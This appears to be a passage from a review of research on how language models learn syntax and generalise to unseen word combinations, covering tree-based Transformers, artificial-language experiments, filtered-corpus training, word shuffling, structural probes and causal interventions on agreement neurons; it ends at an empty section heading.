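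In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) compared 16 designs that predict a sentence's syntax tree along with its words and combine the representations of smaller phrases into representations of larger ones. They trained them all from scratch on the same newspaper text, with trees from a parser. On tests of six kinds of grammatical phenomena, an ordinary GPT-2 scored 64.1, the design closest to Transformer Grammars scored 75.6, and the best tree model scored 82.4.

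Scores depended heavily on the details of the design. Four of the 16 models scored between 40.8 and 51.9, well below the ordinary GPT-2. All four used a small separate network to combine phrases with varying numbers of parts, which it apparently couldn't handle. The tree models also appeared to be worse at predicting text. The ordinary GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.3, while the tree model with the best grammar score had an estimated perplexity of 24.2. Its true perplexity may be lower, because the researchers could add up only a sample of the possible trees for each sentence.

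These models were trained on a parser's output, which gave them information about grammar that the ordinary GPT-2 had to learn from text. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) studies models that are given no trees and must build the structure themselves. It compares three such designs with an ordinary Transformer, each trained on about 100 million tokens of English.

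The ordinary Transformer did best on BLiMP's minimal pairs, with 76.3%, while the other three scored between 69.8% and 73.5%. One of them, GPST, was slightly better on subject-verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%). The trees the models built varied considerably between training runs of the same design on the same text. If the models had learned the one correct structure of English sentences, the trees should have been much more alike.

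GPST had a clearer advantage on artificial languages made of nested brackets. Arps and colleagues designed one of these to resemble grammatical agreement. Each opening bracket had to match its closing bracket in type, but some brackets could match either type, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. The models had to distinguish correct sequences from damaged ones, including sequences longer than any in training. GPST was the most accurate, and its accuracy fell least when matching brackets were far apart.

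A built-in tendency to form trees therefore helped most where the data had a simple nested structure. For English, the large improvements came from models that also learned from a parser. Neither study withheld particular word combinations from training. The improvements therefore concern grammar in general and don't show how the models would handle a familiar noun and verb they had never seen together.

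## Training small models on data with known co-occurrences

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch controls which words appear together in its training data, and so doesn't have to search trillions of tokens for a sentence about a patient treating a doctor. The experimenter can also change one property of the text, keep the rest the same and train again, as Wei and colleagues did when they varied how often particular verbs appeared in BERT's training data. Small models take little compute to train, so the experimenter can repeat the training from many random starting points to see how much a result varies by chance.

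The drawback is that the models are small and the languages are often artificial, with perhaps a hundred words and little of the ambiguity of English. If such a model fails, the cause may be its size or its narrow training data. Success is evidence that word prediction can evidently produce the ability, but a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens may still do the task differently. Training on ordinary text with one pattern removed is more realistic, but the experimenter has to rely on a program to find and remove the examples correctly.

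### Words that give away their roles

In English, doctors usually do the treating, so the word "doctor" hints at its own role. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, built an artificial version of this association and controlled its strength. Each item has five tokens. The first three follow a rule, and the last two start a new sequence that the model must complete by the same rule. With invented words, the two rules look like this:

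| Rule | First sequence | New sequence | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dax wug dax | fep blick … | fep |
| ABB | dax wug wug | fep blick … | blick |

The main model used the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2. In the basic version of the task, any token can play either role, so the model has to identify which earlier token the third one repeats.

Li and Webb then tied some of the tokens to one role during training. At 100% bias, half the vocabulary occurs only as A and the other half only as B. This creates a shortcut that doesn't require comparing tokens. If the third token is an A-only word, the rule must be ABA and the model can copy the fourth token. If it is a B-only word, the model can copy the fifth. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two sets, so that words that had occurred only as A in training appeared as B and the reverse, an artificial equivalent of "the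 patient treats the doctor". The shortcut then always gives the wrong answer, but the rule still works.

On new items from the training distribution, accuracy stayed near the maximum at every level of bias, so an in-distribution test set would have shown no difference between the models. On reversed items, the accuracy of models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens fell as the bias increased, and those trained at 100% bias failed. Models with a larger vocabulary did well on reversed items at every level of bias. A likely reason is that the shortcut requires memorising the role of each token, which is easy for 100 tokens and hard for 10,000, while the rule is equally simple in both cases.

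A model could answer reversed items correctly with another shortcut, by choosing whichever of the two new tokens belongs to the same set as the third token. This works for a reversed ABA item because the third token and the correct answer both come from the former B set. Reversing the roles only in the new sequence would reveal whether a model uses this shortcut. But the shortcut also requires memorising the sets, which gets harder with a large vocabulary, so the rule still better explains those models' success.

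### Swapping the rule inside the model

Li and Webb also used a causal intervention to find out whether the models represented the rule separately from the words. They recorded a model's internal activity at the third token, averaged it over 1,000 ABA items, and did the same for 1,000 ABB items. Then they gave the model a new ABA item and changed its activity z at the third token in every layer:

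z ← z − average(ABA) + average(ABB)

The words of the item stay the same. If the model has a general representation of the rule, it should now complete the sequence as if the rule were ABB. The *flip rate* is the share of items where the model gives the other rule's answer.

The flip rate fell from 98% without bias to nearly 0% at 100% bias. Li and Webb's appendix shows these runs with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the size at which the biased models also failed on reversed roles. The two results are consistent because, when each of the 100 words indicates its role, the model can solve the task without representing the rule in a form it could apply to words in other roles.

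The flip rate, however, adds less independent evidence than it seems. In these runs, Li and Webb measured it on reversed items, where a model that uses the shortcut is already following the wrong rule before the intervention. Also, in a separate experiment on vocabulary size, the unbiased model with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5%, not 98%. A difference in timing could explain this, because with so few tokens the flip rate rises long after accuracy has levelled off. But Li and Webb describe measuring both rates when accuracy first reached 95%, and they don't explain the mismatch.

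The other experiments support the same conclusion as the reversal test. In the vocabulary experiment, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%. Greater variety makes shortcuts harder to use, and Wold and colleagues similarly found that networks generalise better when training combinations have higher entropy.

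Li and Webb found the same tendency in a task closer to language, where the model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall". The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every word occurred only as a name or only as an attribute. This happened even with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, so a large vocabulary does not always prevent the drop.

Extrapolating from small models to large ones is risky, and the error can go in either direction. With 50 tokens, Li and Webb's 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A two-layer model with less than 1% as many parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. The larger model had enough capacity to find the shortcut quickly. We can't infer much from either result about a model trained on varied text, and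 Li and Webb note that their networks developed only some of the mechanisms that other researchers have found in large language models.

### Preserving a pepper

Li and Webb's tokens are arbitrary and resemble each other only in role. *Compositional Generalization in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mao, Huebner and Willits, 2024) uses an artificial language whose words have similarities beyond their roles. Each sentence names a person, an action, an object and sometimes an instrument, as in "John preserve cucumber with vinegar". The instrument depends on both the verb and the object. People preserve vegetables with vinegar but fruit with a dehydrator, and they grow vegetables with fertilizer.

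In the training data, "pepper" never occurs with an instrument. But it shares verbs such as "dice" with "cucumber" and "potato", and fruits never occur with "dice", so a model can learn that a pepper is like a cucumber. The test is whether the model predicts "vinegar" after "John preserve pepper with".

The table shows how often each model picked the right instrument, averaged over 30 training runs. HAL is a co-occurrence model that represents each word by counts of its neighbours.

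| Model | Seen combinations (%) | Unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HAL, adding the word vectors | 25 | 28 |
| HAL, multiplying the word vectors | 27 | 23 |
| LSTM | 84 | 26 |
| LSTM, also trained on reversed sentences | 86 | 57 |
| Small GPT-2 | 100 | 87 |

HAL failed even on combinations in its training text, rating vinegar and the dehydrator as equally suitable for preserving a cucumber. The LSTM learned most of the combinations it was trained on but rarely extended them to "pepper".

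Mao, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in a Graph-based Model of Distributional Semantics*, suggest why recurrent networks have trouble with this language. A network that predicts the next word tends to group words by what comes after them. "Cucumber" and "pepper" follow the same verbs, but "cucumber" often has "with" after it and "pepper" never does, so next-word prediction does little to group them. Reversing the sentences puts the shared verbs after the nouns, which would explain why the extra training helped the LSTM so much.

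*Success and failure of compositional generalisation in distributional models of language* (2025) reports the same division. Transformers generalised, and so did networks built as graphs of words and phrases, but co-occurrence models and recurrent networks did not.

The 87% is probably a favourable estimate for the small GPT-2, because Mao and colleagues chose each network's settings by how well it did on the generalisation task itself. In the 2022 study, a one-layer Transformer scored close to 100% during tuning but averaged 43% on unseen combinations when trained on ten new versions of the corpus. That test was slightly stricter, since the model also had to rank the dehydrator second. The two studies show that a small Transformer can generalise in this way, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

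Mao and colleagues argue that the small GPT-2 had learned something like phrase structure, because the instrument depends on the phrase "preserve pepper" and not on either word alone. They did not examine its attention patterns to check, and a similarity-based learner could get the answer without phrases. Suppose it estimates the instruments for "pepper" from "cucumber" and "potato", which occur with vinegar and fertilizer equally often. "Preserve" occurs with vinegar and the dehydrator equally often. Multiplying the two estimates gives

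- vinegar: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- fertilizer: 0.5 × 0 = 0
- dehydrator: 0 × 0.5 = 0

Success on "preserve pepper" rules out a lookup learner and makes a simple association learner unlikely, but similarity-based generalisation remains possible.

How much the Transformer design matters is also less clear than the table suggests. Li and Webb trained a plain network without attention on their task, and its flip rate reached 100% in all five runs. That network trained on millions of items, whereas Mao and colleagues' language has at most 576 distinct sentences. A design that suits the task may matter most when data is limited.

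### Categories that word counts cannot reveal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, designed a language in which counts of single words are useless for one of the distinctions a model must learn. Each sequence has seven tokens, most of them noise (U). Some sequences contain the pattern BAA, and these also contain a word of category M. Others contain ABA and a word of category N:

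- M U B A A U U
- U A B A U U N

The letters stand for categories of words, with 20 words in each category except the noise, which has 100. The model is given only the words, not their categories. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so M and N words occur with the same A and B words equally often. The researchers also added sequences that made M and N words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. A model can therefore distinguish the M and N categories only by using the order of the A and B words.

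By step 4,000 of training, a small BERT-style model had separated the A words from the B words in its internal representations. The M and N words still formed a single cluster at that point, but had separated by step 39,200. The researchers also trained a model on a control language in which they replaced every BAA with ABA, so that M and N words appeared in the same contexts. That model did not separate them in 1.5 million steps.

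In a second test, which used prediction, the model received a B word and an A word with a gap on each side of the pair. The other A word belonged in the gap after the pair if an M word appeared elsewhere in the sequence, and in the gap before the pair if an N word did. Averaged over 100 training runs, the probability that the models gave to A words in the correct gap approached 1. The models had not seen the four-word combinations in the test items during training, but they had seen the pairs of words within them.

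An association learner could not do this, and the result meets the definition of using syntax. But it is still a kind of statistical learning, because someone could also find the categories by counting how often each M or N word shares a sequence with two adjacent A words. Wang, Chen and colleagues mainly argue that once a model has learned a structure, it can track what occurs with that structure, much as it does for a word. If they are right, learning syntax is partly learning co-occurrence at a more abstract level.

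In the prediction tests, the models began to associate M and N words with the right pattern as soon as they began to detect the patterns, although they generally mastered the patterns first. Learning the patterns and learning their contexts therefore overlapped more than the gap between 4,000 and 39,200 steps might suggest.

### Removing "a beautiful five days" from real text

Filtered-corpus training brings the same control to ordinary text, one pattern at a time. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. They trained Transformers on about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 such phrases in that text, in about 0.02% of the utterances, then removed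 them all and trained new models.

The models then had to prefer a correct phrase to four damaged versions of it. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase C by

score(C) = (1 / length of C) × log [P(C | the words before it) / P₀(C)]

where P₀ is the probability based only on how common each word is. Dividing by P₀ keeps a phrase from scoring badly just because its words are rare. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase beat all four alternatives, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

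Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models trained on the text with all 2,448 phrases removed still passed 47%. Models based on counts of two-word or four-word sequences passed none, even when the phrases were left in the text.

The filter may have missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample it found 17 of 18, and the one it missed apparently contained a typo. To test whether a few missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald simulated a filter that overlooks 300 cases by replacing 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version. Their conclusions did not change. Models trained on a full set of scrambled phrases, such as "five beautiful a days", passed only 37% of the items that tested this order, but about 43% of those that tested the real English order, which they had never encountered. The rest of the English text evidently supports "a beautiful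 five days" much better than it supports the scrambled version.

Part of that support comes from phrases like "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural amount as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed these as well, the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had much less effect. In another experiment, they left some of the target phrases in. Models generalised better when those phrases had varied adjectives, numbers and nouns than when the same few words were repeated.

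These models were therefore extending a pattern from related constructions, not looking up stored phrases. This is also generalisation by similarity, but between grammatical patterns instead of words. It is closer to what linguists mean by syntax than generalising from "cucumber" to "pepper" is.

### When removing the examples removes the ability

Results for other patterns are mixed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes experiments by Patil, Jumelet and colleagues on a Wikipedia collection of 83 million words. They filtered out, for example, every sentence in which a phrase like "on the table" modifies the subject. Small networks failed to generalize to such sentences in COGS, but the surrounding text here is much richer. Across the patterns tested, filtering had little effect on the models' ability to prefer grammatical sentences, and the researchers concluded that models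 can learn grammar from indirect evidence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, got a very different result with GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed four patterns from the training text, one at a time. One was the use of words like "anymore", which need a negative or something similar. "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" is not in most English. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on such pairs was 86% after training on the full text and 54% after filtering, and guessing would give 50%. At the two largest training sizes, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. The exception was the pattern that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars". The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples of it.

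Filtering hurt performance more as the amount of training data increased. This is partly because the smallest models already performed poorly, scoring below chance on two of the patterns even when trained on the full text. But it also means that 5.6 billion tokens of other English did not make up for the missing examples.

The choice of patterns probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that they expected to depend on particular examples. Removing the correct uses of "anymore" removes nearly every use of the word, because people rarely write it in other contexts. The model trained on the filtered text then has to judge a word it has hardly seen, so the test measures vocabulary as much as grammar. Removing phrases like "a beautiful five days" leaves each of their words common in the filtered text, and only this kind of filtering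 produces unseen combinations in the strict sense. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

They mention another negative result, by Oba and colleagues in 2024, who added invented words to the training text. Models learned how to use these words from sentences like "[word] loves herself" but not from less direct sentences like "[word] helping the child loves herself".

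If models learn from indirect evidence, influence functions can help find it. They estimate which training examples most affected a given output, without retraining the model for each example. Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the most influential sentences lacked the tested pattern but were related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests the effect of removing such sentences. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

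### Scrambling the small words

Altering a whole class of words in every sentence, rather than filtering out a few sentences, shows what models learn grammar from. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) changed the function words in Wikipedia text, such as "the", "of" and "is", but kept the nouns, main verbs and other content words. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on each version, along with a 5-gram model based on counts of word sequences. They tested both models on minimal pairs from BLiMP, altered in the same way as the training text, where guessing would score 50%.

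| Function words in the training text | Example | 5-gram model (%) | GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden | 55.5 | 72.7 |
| One word for each category | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden | 55.4 | 70.9 |
| Moved away from the edges of phrases | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden | 54.5 | 69.7 |
| Chosen according to the next word | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden | 56.1 | 67.4 |
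| Chosen at random | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden | 53.4 | 67.0 |
| Removed | dog happily chasing dog garden | 54.1 | 60.7 |

Every version of a sentence has the same content words, and so the same co-occurrences among them. Removing the function words still shrank GPT-2's lead over the 5-gram model from 17.2 points to 6.6, which would be unlikely if GPT-2 had learned to tell good sentences from bad ones by those co-occurrences alone.

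Choosing each function word according to the next word is the most informative change. This strongly links neighbouring words but destroys the link between function words and phrase types. The 5-gram model improved slightly, while GPT-2 lost 5.3 points, evidently because it had been using function words as signs of grammatical structure, which the 5-gram model barely does.

Some of the loss occurs because words like "these" and "are" show whether a noun is singular or plural, so changing them removes information about agreement as well as phrases. GPT-2's accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 68.5% to 56.0% when the function words were random.

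The 5-gram model's 55.5% on BLiMP is above chance, so some pairs can be solved from short word sequences alone. Yang and colleagues therefore treat BLiMP as an indirect measure of grammar. GPT-2's 17-point lead may not come entirely from syntax either, because GPT-2 can also use similarity between words and associations over longer distances, which a 5-gram model cannot.

### Whether co-occurrence comes first

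Training from scratch also lets researchers test a model at many points during training. Several of these experiments suggest that models rely first on simple co-occurrence and later on something more general, but the order isn't the same in every experiment.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* is the study of child-directed speech in which models' progress diverged from co-occurrence counts later in training. The researchers gave each word two unrelated codes, one for speech and one for descriptions of the scene, and a model had to learn that a book in the scene makes the spoken word "book" more likely. For each of 100 nouns, they measured how much the right object helped:

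gain = −log P(word | a different object) + log P(word | the matching object)

At each point in training, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in gain between words that co-occurrence counts could explain. In Transformers, R² rose sharply at first and then fell, while the average gain kept growing. In an LSTM, R² kept rising, but the gain was small.

The fall in R² suggests that the Transformers moved beyond co-occurrence, but it could have another cause. R² measures how well the counts explain differences between words. Once a model has learned both common and rare words well, those differences may shrink or depend on other things, even if the model learned every word from co-occurrence. The experiment also tests linking words to objects, not grammar.

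*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked how GPT-2 learned verbs and sentence structures and found no early stage in which the model treated each verb separately. As soon as the model showed any sign of having learned a structure for particular verbs, it treated other verbs of the same class similarly. But it did not learn a structure for all verbs at once. For example, it learned relative clauses with one class of verbs earlier than with another.

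Li and Webb's vocabulary experiment offers one way to reconcile these findings. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, their models used a shortcut first and developed a general representation of the rule much later, but with 500 or more tokens, accuracy and the flip rate rose together. English verbs are numerous and their classes share many contexts, so a model may gain little from learning them one by one. By contrast, the code for the spoken word "book" does not resemble the code for the book in the scene, so at first a model can learn that the two belong together only from how often they co-occur.

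## Checking what information the model uses: shuffled words, probes and interventions

A model that handles unseen combinations may be applying a rule or relying on similar words, and its answers often look the same either way. To learn more, researchers can scramble the words to see whether the model's performance depends on their order, train a probe to read grammatical information from the model's internal activity, or change that activity and see whether the output changes. The table lists these checks from weakest to strongest.

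| Check | If there is an effect | If there is no effect | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the words | Word order helped, or the scrambled text was too unfamiliar | A model can do this task without word order | Concluding that the model can't use word order on any task |
| Training a probe | The activity contains the information | The information is absent, or the probe can't read it | Concluding that the model uses everything a probe can read |
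| Intervening on the activity | The changed part affects the output in the tested sentences | That part doesn't matter, or other parts make up for it | Concluding that the part does the same job for all words |

### Where to shuffle

An experimenter can scramble the test sentences, the fine-tuning examples or the pre-training text. Scrambling the test sentences takes the least work, but the result is hard to interpret. A model may do worse just because it has rarely processed scrambled text, or it may do well because it can work out the original order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* reports that scrambling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks. The drop was small or absent when a language model first guessed the original order from the scrambled words.

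Scrambling the fine-tuning examples shows whether a model learns the word order it needs during fine-tuning, while scrambling the pre-training text shows how much it needed real sentences before that. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) did both with RoBERTa in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pre-trained it from scratch on several versions of the same books and Wikipedia articles. In one version, they moved every word of every sentence to a new position. In another, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which removed co-occurrence patterns as well as word order. They then fine-tuned each model on normal English.

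The table's second column shows the average loss on the comprehension tasks, in percentage points. The third shows accuracy at recognising paraphrases when the two sentences share most of their words. The agreement tests involved no fine-tuning, and guessing would score 50% on them.

| Pre-training text | Average loss | Paraphrases (%) | Agreement, Wikipedia sentences (%) | Agreement, nonce sentences (%) |
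|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 94.5 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 3.3 | 89.7 | 59.0 | 68.1 |
| Random words | 18 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 60.9 |

Shuffling the words lowered scores on the comprehension tasks only a little, but removing co-occurrences as well lowered them a lot. Sinha and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa's success on such tasks comes mostly from co-occurrence statistics, including complex patterns among many words.

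When they also scrambled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks, one of them spotting duplicate questions. It fell noticeably on the others, and the paraphrase task was among the most dependent on word order. So some of these tasks hardly need word order, and for others RoBERTa can learn what it needs to know about word order during fine-tuning.

Agreement depended much more on word order. The model was tested without fine-tuning, so it had no later chance to learn from normal sentences, and its accuracy on Wikipedia sentences fell by 32 points. On nonce sentences, normal pre-training gave no clear advantage, but those scores varied by 12 to 14 points (one standard deviation), which is too noisy to show whether RoBERTa could use word order without familiar associations.

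### What survived the shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens of a long word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

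Short sentences also keep some of their order by chance when shuffled. Only two arrangements of "doctors heal wounds" move every word, "heal wounds doctors" and "wounds doctors heal", and each keeps one of the original neighbouring pairs. In smaller models, Ravishankar and colleagues found traces of order even when they shuffled after splitting the words into pieces. Some words are more common in short sentences, which links them weakly to particular positions.

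To see what the full-sized models had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for a model with no information about word positions. These scores are limited evidence of learning, because the first two models receive each word's position as part of their input and only have to pass it on. Stronger evidence is that the shuffled model had learned similar codes for nearby positions and often attended to neighbouring words.

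Ravishankar and colleagues also found tasks on which shuffling lowered scores more. In one type, the model must identify what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a large test of this type, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where chance is 50%. On a reading comprehension test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. Both tests exclude many items that a model could solve from superficial cues.

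The shuffled RoBERTa could therefore still use some sentence structure, so the 3.3-point difference probably understates what word order contributes. The shuffled encoder in the layout study could use even more, since it had learned from normal text. But the reply doesn't overturn Sinha and colleagues' finding that many popular tasks need little word order, so good scores on those tasks remain weak evidence that a model uses syntax.

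### Whether larger models depend less on syntax

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that models rely less on syntax and more on meaning as they grow. They trained models of different sizes on altered English text, then measured how much higher the perplexity was than on unaltered text. Some alterations followed a fixed rule, such as putting all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones, or using the same scrambled order for every sentence of a given length. Another shuffled each sentence at random. The table gives the increase in perplexity as a percentage.

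| Model | Parameters (billions) | Even before odd | Same scrambled order for each length | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 17.0 | 39.3 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 15.0 | 36.6 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 39.3 |

Larger models' performance generally dropped less when a fixed rule reordered the words, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a shift from syntax to meaning. But a fixed rule preserves the information about word order, so a model that has learned the rule can still use syntax. The result may only show that larger models are better at learning such rules. The trend is also uneven, since among the Qwen models, which all trained on the same amount of text, the drop from the fixed scrambled order hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

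Of these changes, only random shuffling removes word order. If larger models depended less on syntax, shuffling should hurt them less, but in both families it hurt the larger models more. Jia and colleagues explain that random shuffling also destroys meaning, since nobody can tell from shuffled words whether the earth revolves around the sun or the sun around the earth. That is true, but it is a reason to think that large models still need word order to get the meaning. The comparison can't settle the question, because no model can predict a random order, so perplexity would rise no matter how much a model used syntax.

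Jia and colleagues also disabled parts of each model one layer at a time. Disabling higher layers did much less damage in larger models, while the effect of disabling lower layers changed little with model size. They assume, from earlier research, that lower layers mostly handle syntax and higher layers meaning. If so, the larger models depended less on the layers that handle meaning, which is nearly the opposite of the claim. A simpler explanation is that larger models tend to have more layers, so each one matters less.

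The study is good evidence that large models can adapt to strange but regular word orders, but it doesn't show that these models depend less on syntax.

### Recovering a parse tree from word vectors

Probes can test for more specific information, such as which words belong together grammatically. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known kind, the structural probe, in 2019. It is designed to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

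In "the mouse by the cat moves", a link joins "mouse" to "moves" because the mouse is the subject. Another link joins "cat" to "mouse" because "by the cat" describes the mouse. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" is two links from "moves" even though the two words are adjacent.

The probe estimates these distances from the model's vectors for the words:

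distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words. The matrix B turns their difference into a new vector, and the squared length of that vector is the estimate. Experimenters train the probe on sentences whose trees people have drawn, adjusting B, but not the language model, to bring the estimates close to the distances in those trees.

A program then turns the distances into a tree. It links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and skips any link that would create a loop. Suppose the probe estimates a distance of 1.1 between "mouse" and "moves", 1.2 between "mouse" and "cat", and 1.9 between "cat" and "moves". The program makes the first two links and skips the third, which gives the correct structure for these three words.

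Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested how well structural probes work on ordinary web text and on controlled sentences generated from templates. They trained the probes, and a variant that also predicts the type and direction of each link between words, on activity from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large.

Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. This is some evidence that models represent grammatical links separately from word associations. But Diego-Simón and colleagues cite an earlier test, by Maudslay and Cotterell, in which such probes didn't generalise to sentences with invented words. The two results may be compatible, because a model has already learned the grammatical category of a surprising but familiar word and has to infer that of an invented one.

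The probes had much more trouble with distance. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", the probes produced more wrong structures than correct ones, often because they linked the verb to the nearer noun. These errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both were plural, so the verb form didn't show which one was the subject.

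The language models don't necessarily make the same mistakes as the probes. Most of the probes' training examples linked neighbouring words, which may have biased the probes towards short links. Probes of this kind also can't read information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Why readable information may go unused

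A probe can also succeed even when the model has learned no syntax. Sinha and colleagues trained a parsing probe on each version of RoBERTa. The probes recovered 80% of the grammatical links from the normal model and 74% from the model pre-trained on random words.

The second model had never processed a real sentence before the test, so it can't have learned English syntax. The words and their positions evidently gave the probe enough information to learn much of the parsing itself. For instance, the probe could learn that "the" usually belongs to a noun shortly after it. Without the comparison, 74% might have looked like good evidence that the model knew grammar.

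Li and Kim used simple grammaticality probes, which are less able to learn a task themselves. When they trained the probes on plausible sentences and tested them on sentences whose verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects, accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The information these probes use therefore depends little on familiar word combinations.

Even then, the model may not use the information when it produces an answer. Suppose one layer encodes that "patient" is the subject of "the patient treats the doctor", but later layers base the answer on the fact that doctors usually treat patients. A probe on the first layer would identify the subject correctly, while the model would still answer that the doctor gives the treatment. Something similar may have happened in the layout study, where one system's phrase structure was easy to read but its layouts for unusual captions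 didn't improve. It is also unclear whether BERT uses the information in its role-sensitive attention heads, because a classifier found them by reading their activity.

### Swapping singular for plural

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter can change that information inside the model and leave the words alone. For subject-verb agreement, this takes four steps:

1. Give the model "the key to the cabinet" and note how strongly it prefers "is" to "are".
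2. Give it "the keys to the cabinet" and record its internal activity.
3. Give it the singular version again, but replace the activity of one component with the recorded activity from the plural version.
4. Check whether its preference has moved towards "are".

A component can be a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. If the preference changes, the component carries information about number that affects the verb. If it doesn't, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may carry the same information.

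In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied this method to individual neurons in GPT-2 and two other models. They used six sentence structures with 300 sentence beginnings each, and combined nouns and verbs at random so that the results wouldn't depend on familiar pairs.

Finlayson and colleagues found two patterns in GPT-2. When the subject came right before the verb, the neurons' influence grew steadily towards the final layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the influence peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, while XLNet had a single pattern for all structures. The researchers suggest that XLNet differs because it is trained to predict words in many different orders.

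GPT-2 seems to have one mechanism for agreement between neighbouring words and another for agreement at a distance. Structures that linguists would consider similar also tended to share more of their influential neurons. However, this comparison used the layer where the match was best, so it probably overstates the overall similarity.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the process in more detail in Pythia 1B. They measured the model's preference as

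G = log [P(verb form that fits the original subject) / P(other form)]

and the effect of a swap as

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_other)

G_other is the value when the sentence really contains the other form of the noun. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the activity has the same effect as changing the noun itself.

They found a set of 18 neurons and one attention head that does most of this work. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries the information to the point where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the verb's probabilities. On sentences like the one about keys, G was 3.48 for the original noun and −3.48 for its counterpart. Swapping the activity of the whole set gave −2.29, so

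sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

They also replaced the set's activity with its average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. G then fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76.

The set had similar effects in sentences with relative clauses (80–89% sufficiency) and in examples from Wikipedia (82%). A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about agreement, so the set isn't the complete mechanism. Yao and colleagues chose it partly by hand, so there may be smaller or better sets.

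The same behaviour can come from different components at different points in training. Pythia 1B was already 99% accurate on these sentences after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and ended at 95%. In between, a different attention head took over, and the model came to rely on fewer neurons at the subject. Yao and colleagues compare this to networks that first memorise a task and later learn a more general solution, though they haven't shown that the early version memorised anything.

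### Whether the same components work for other words

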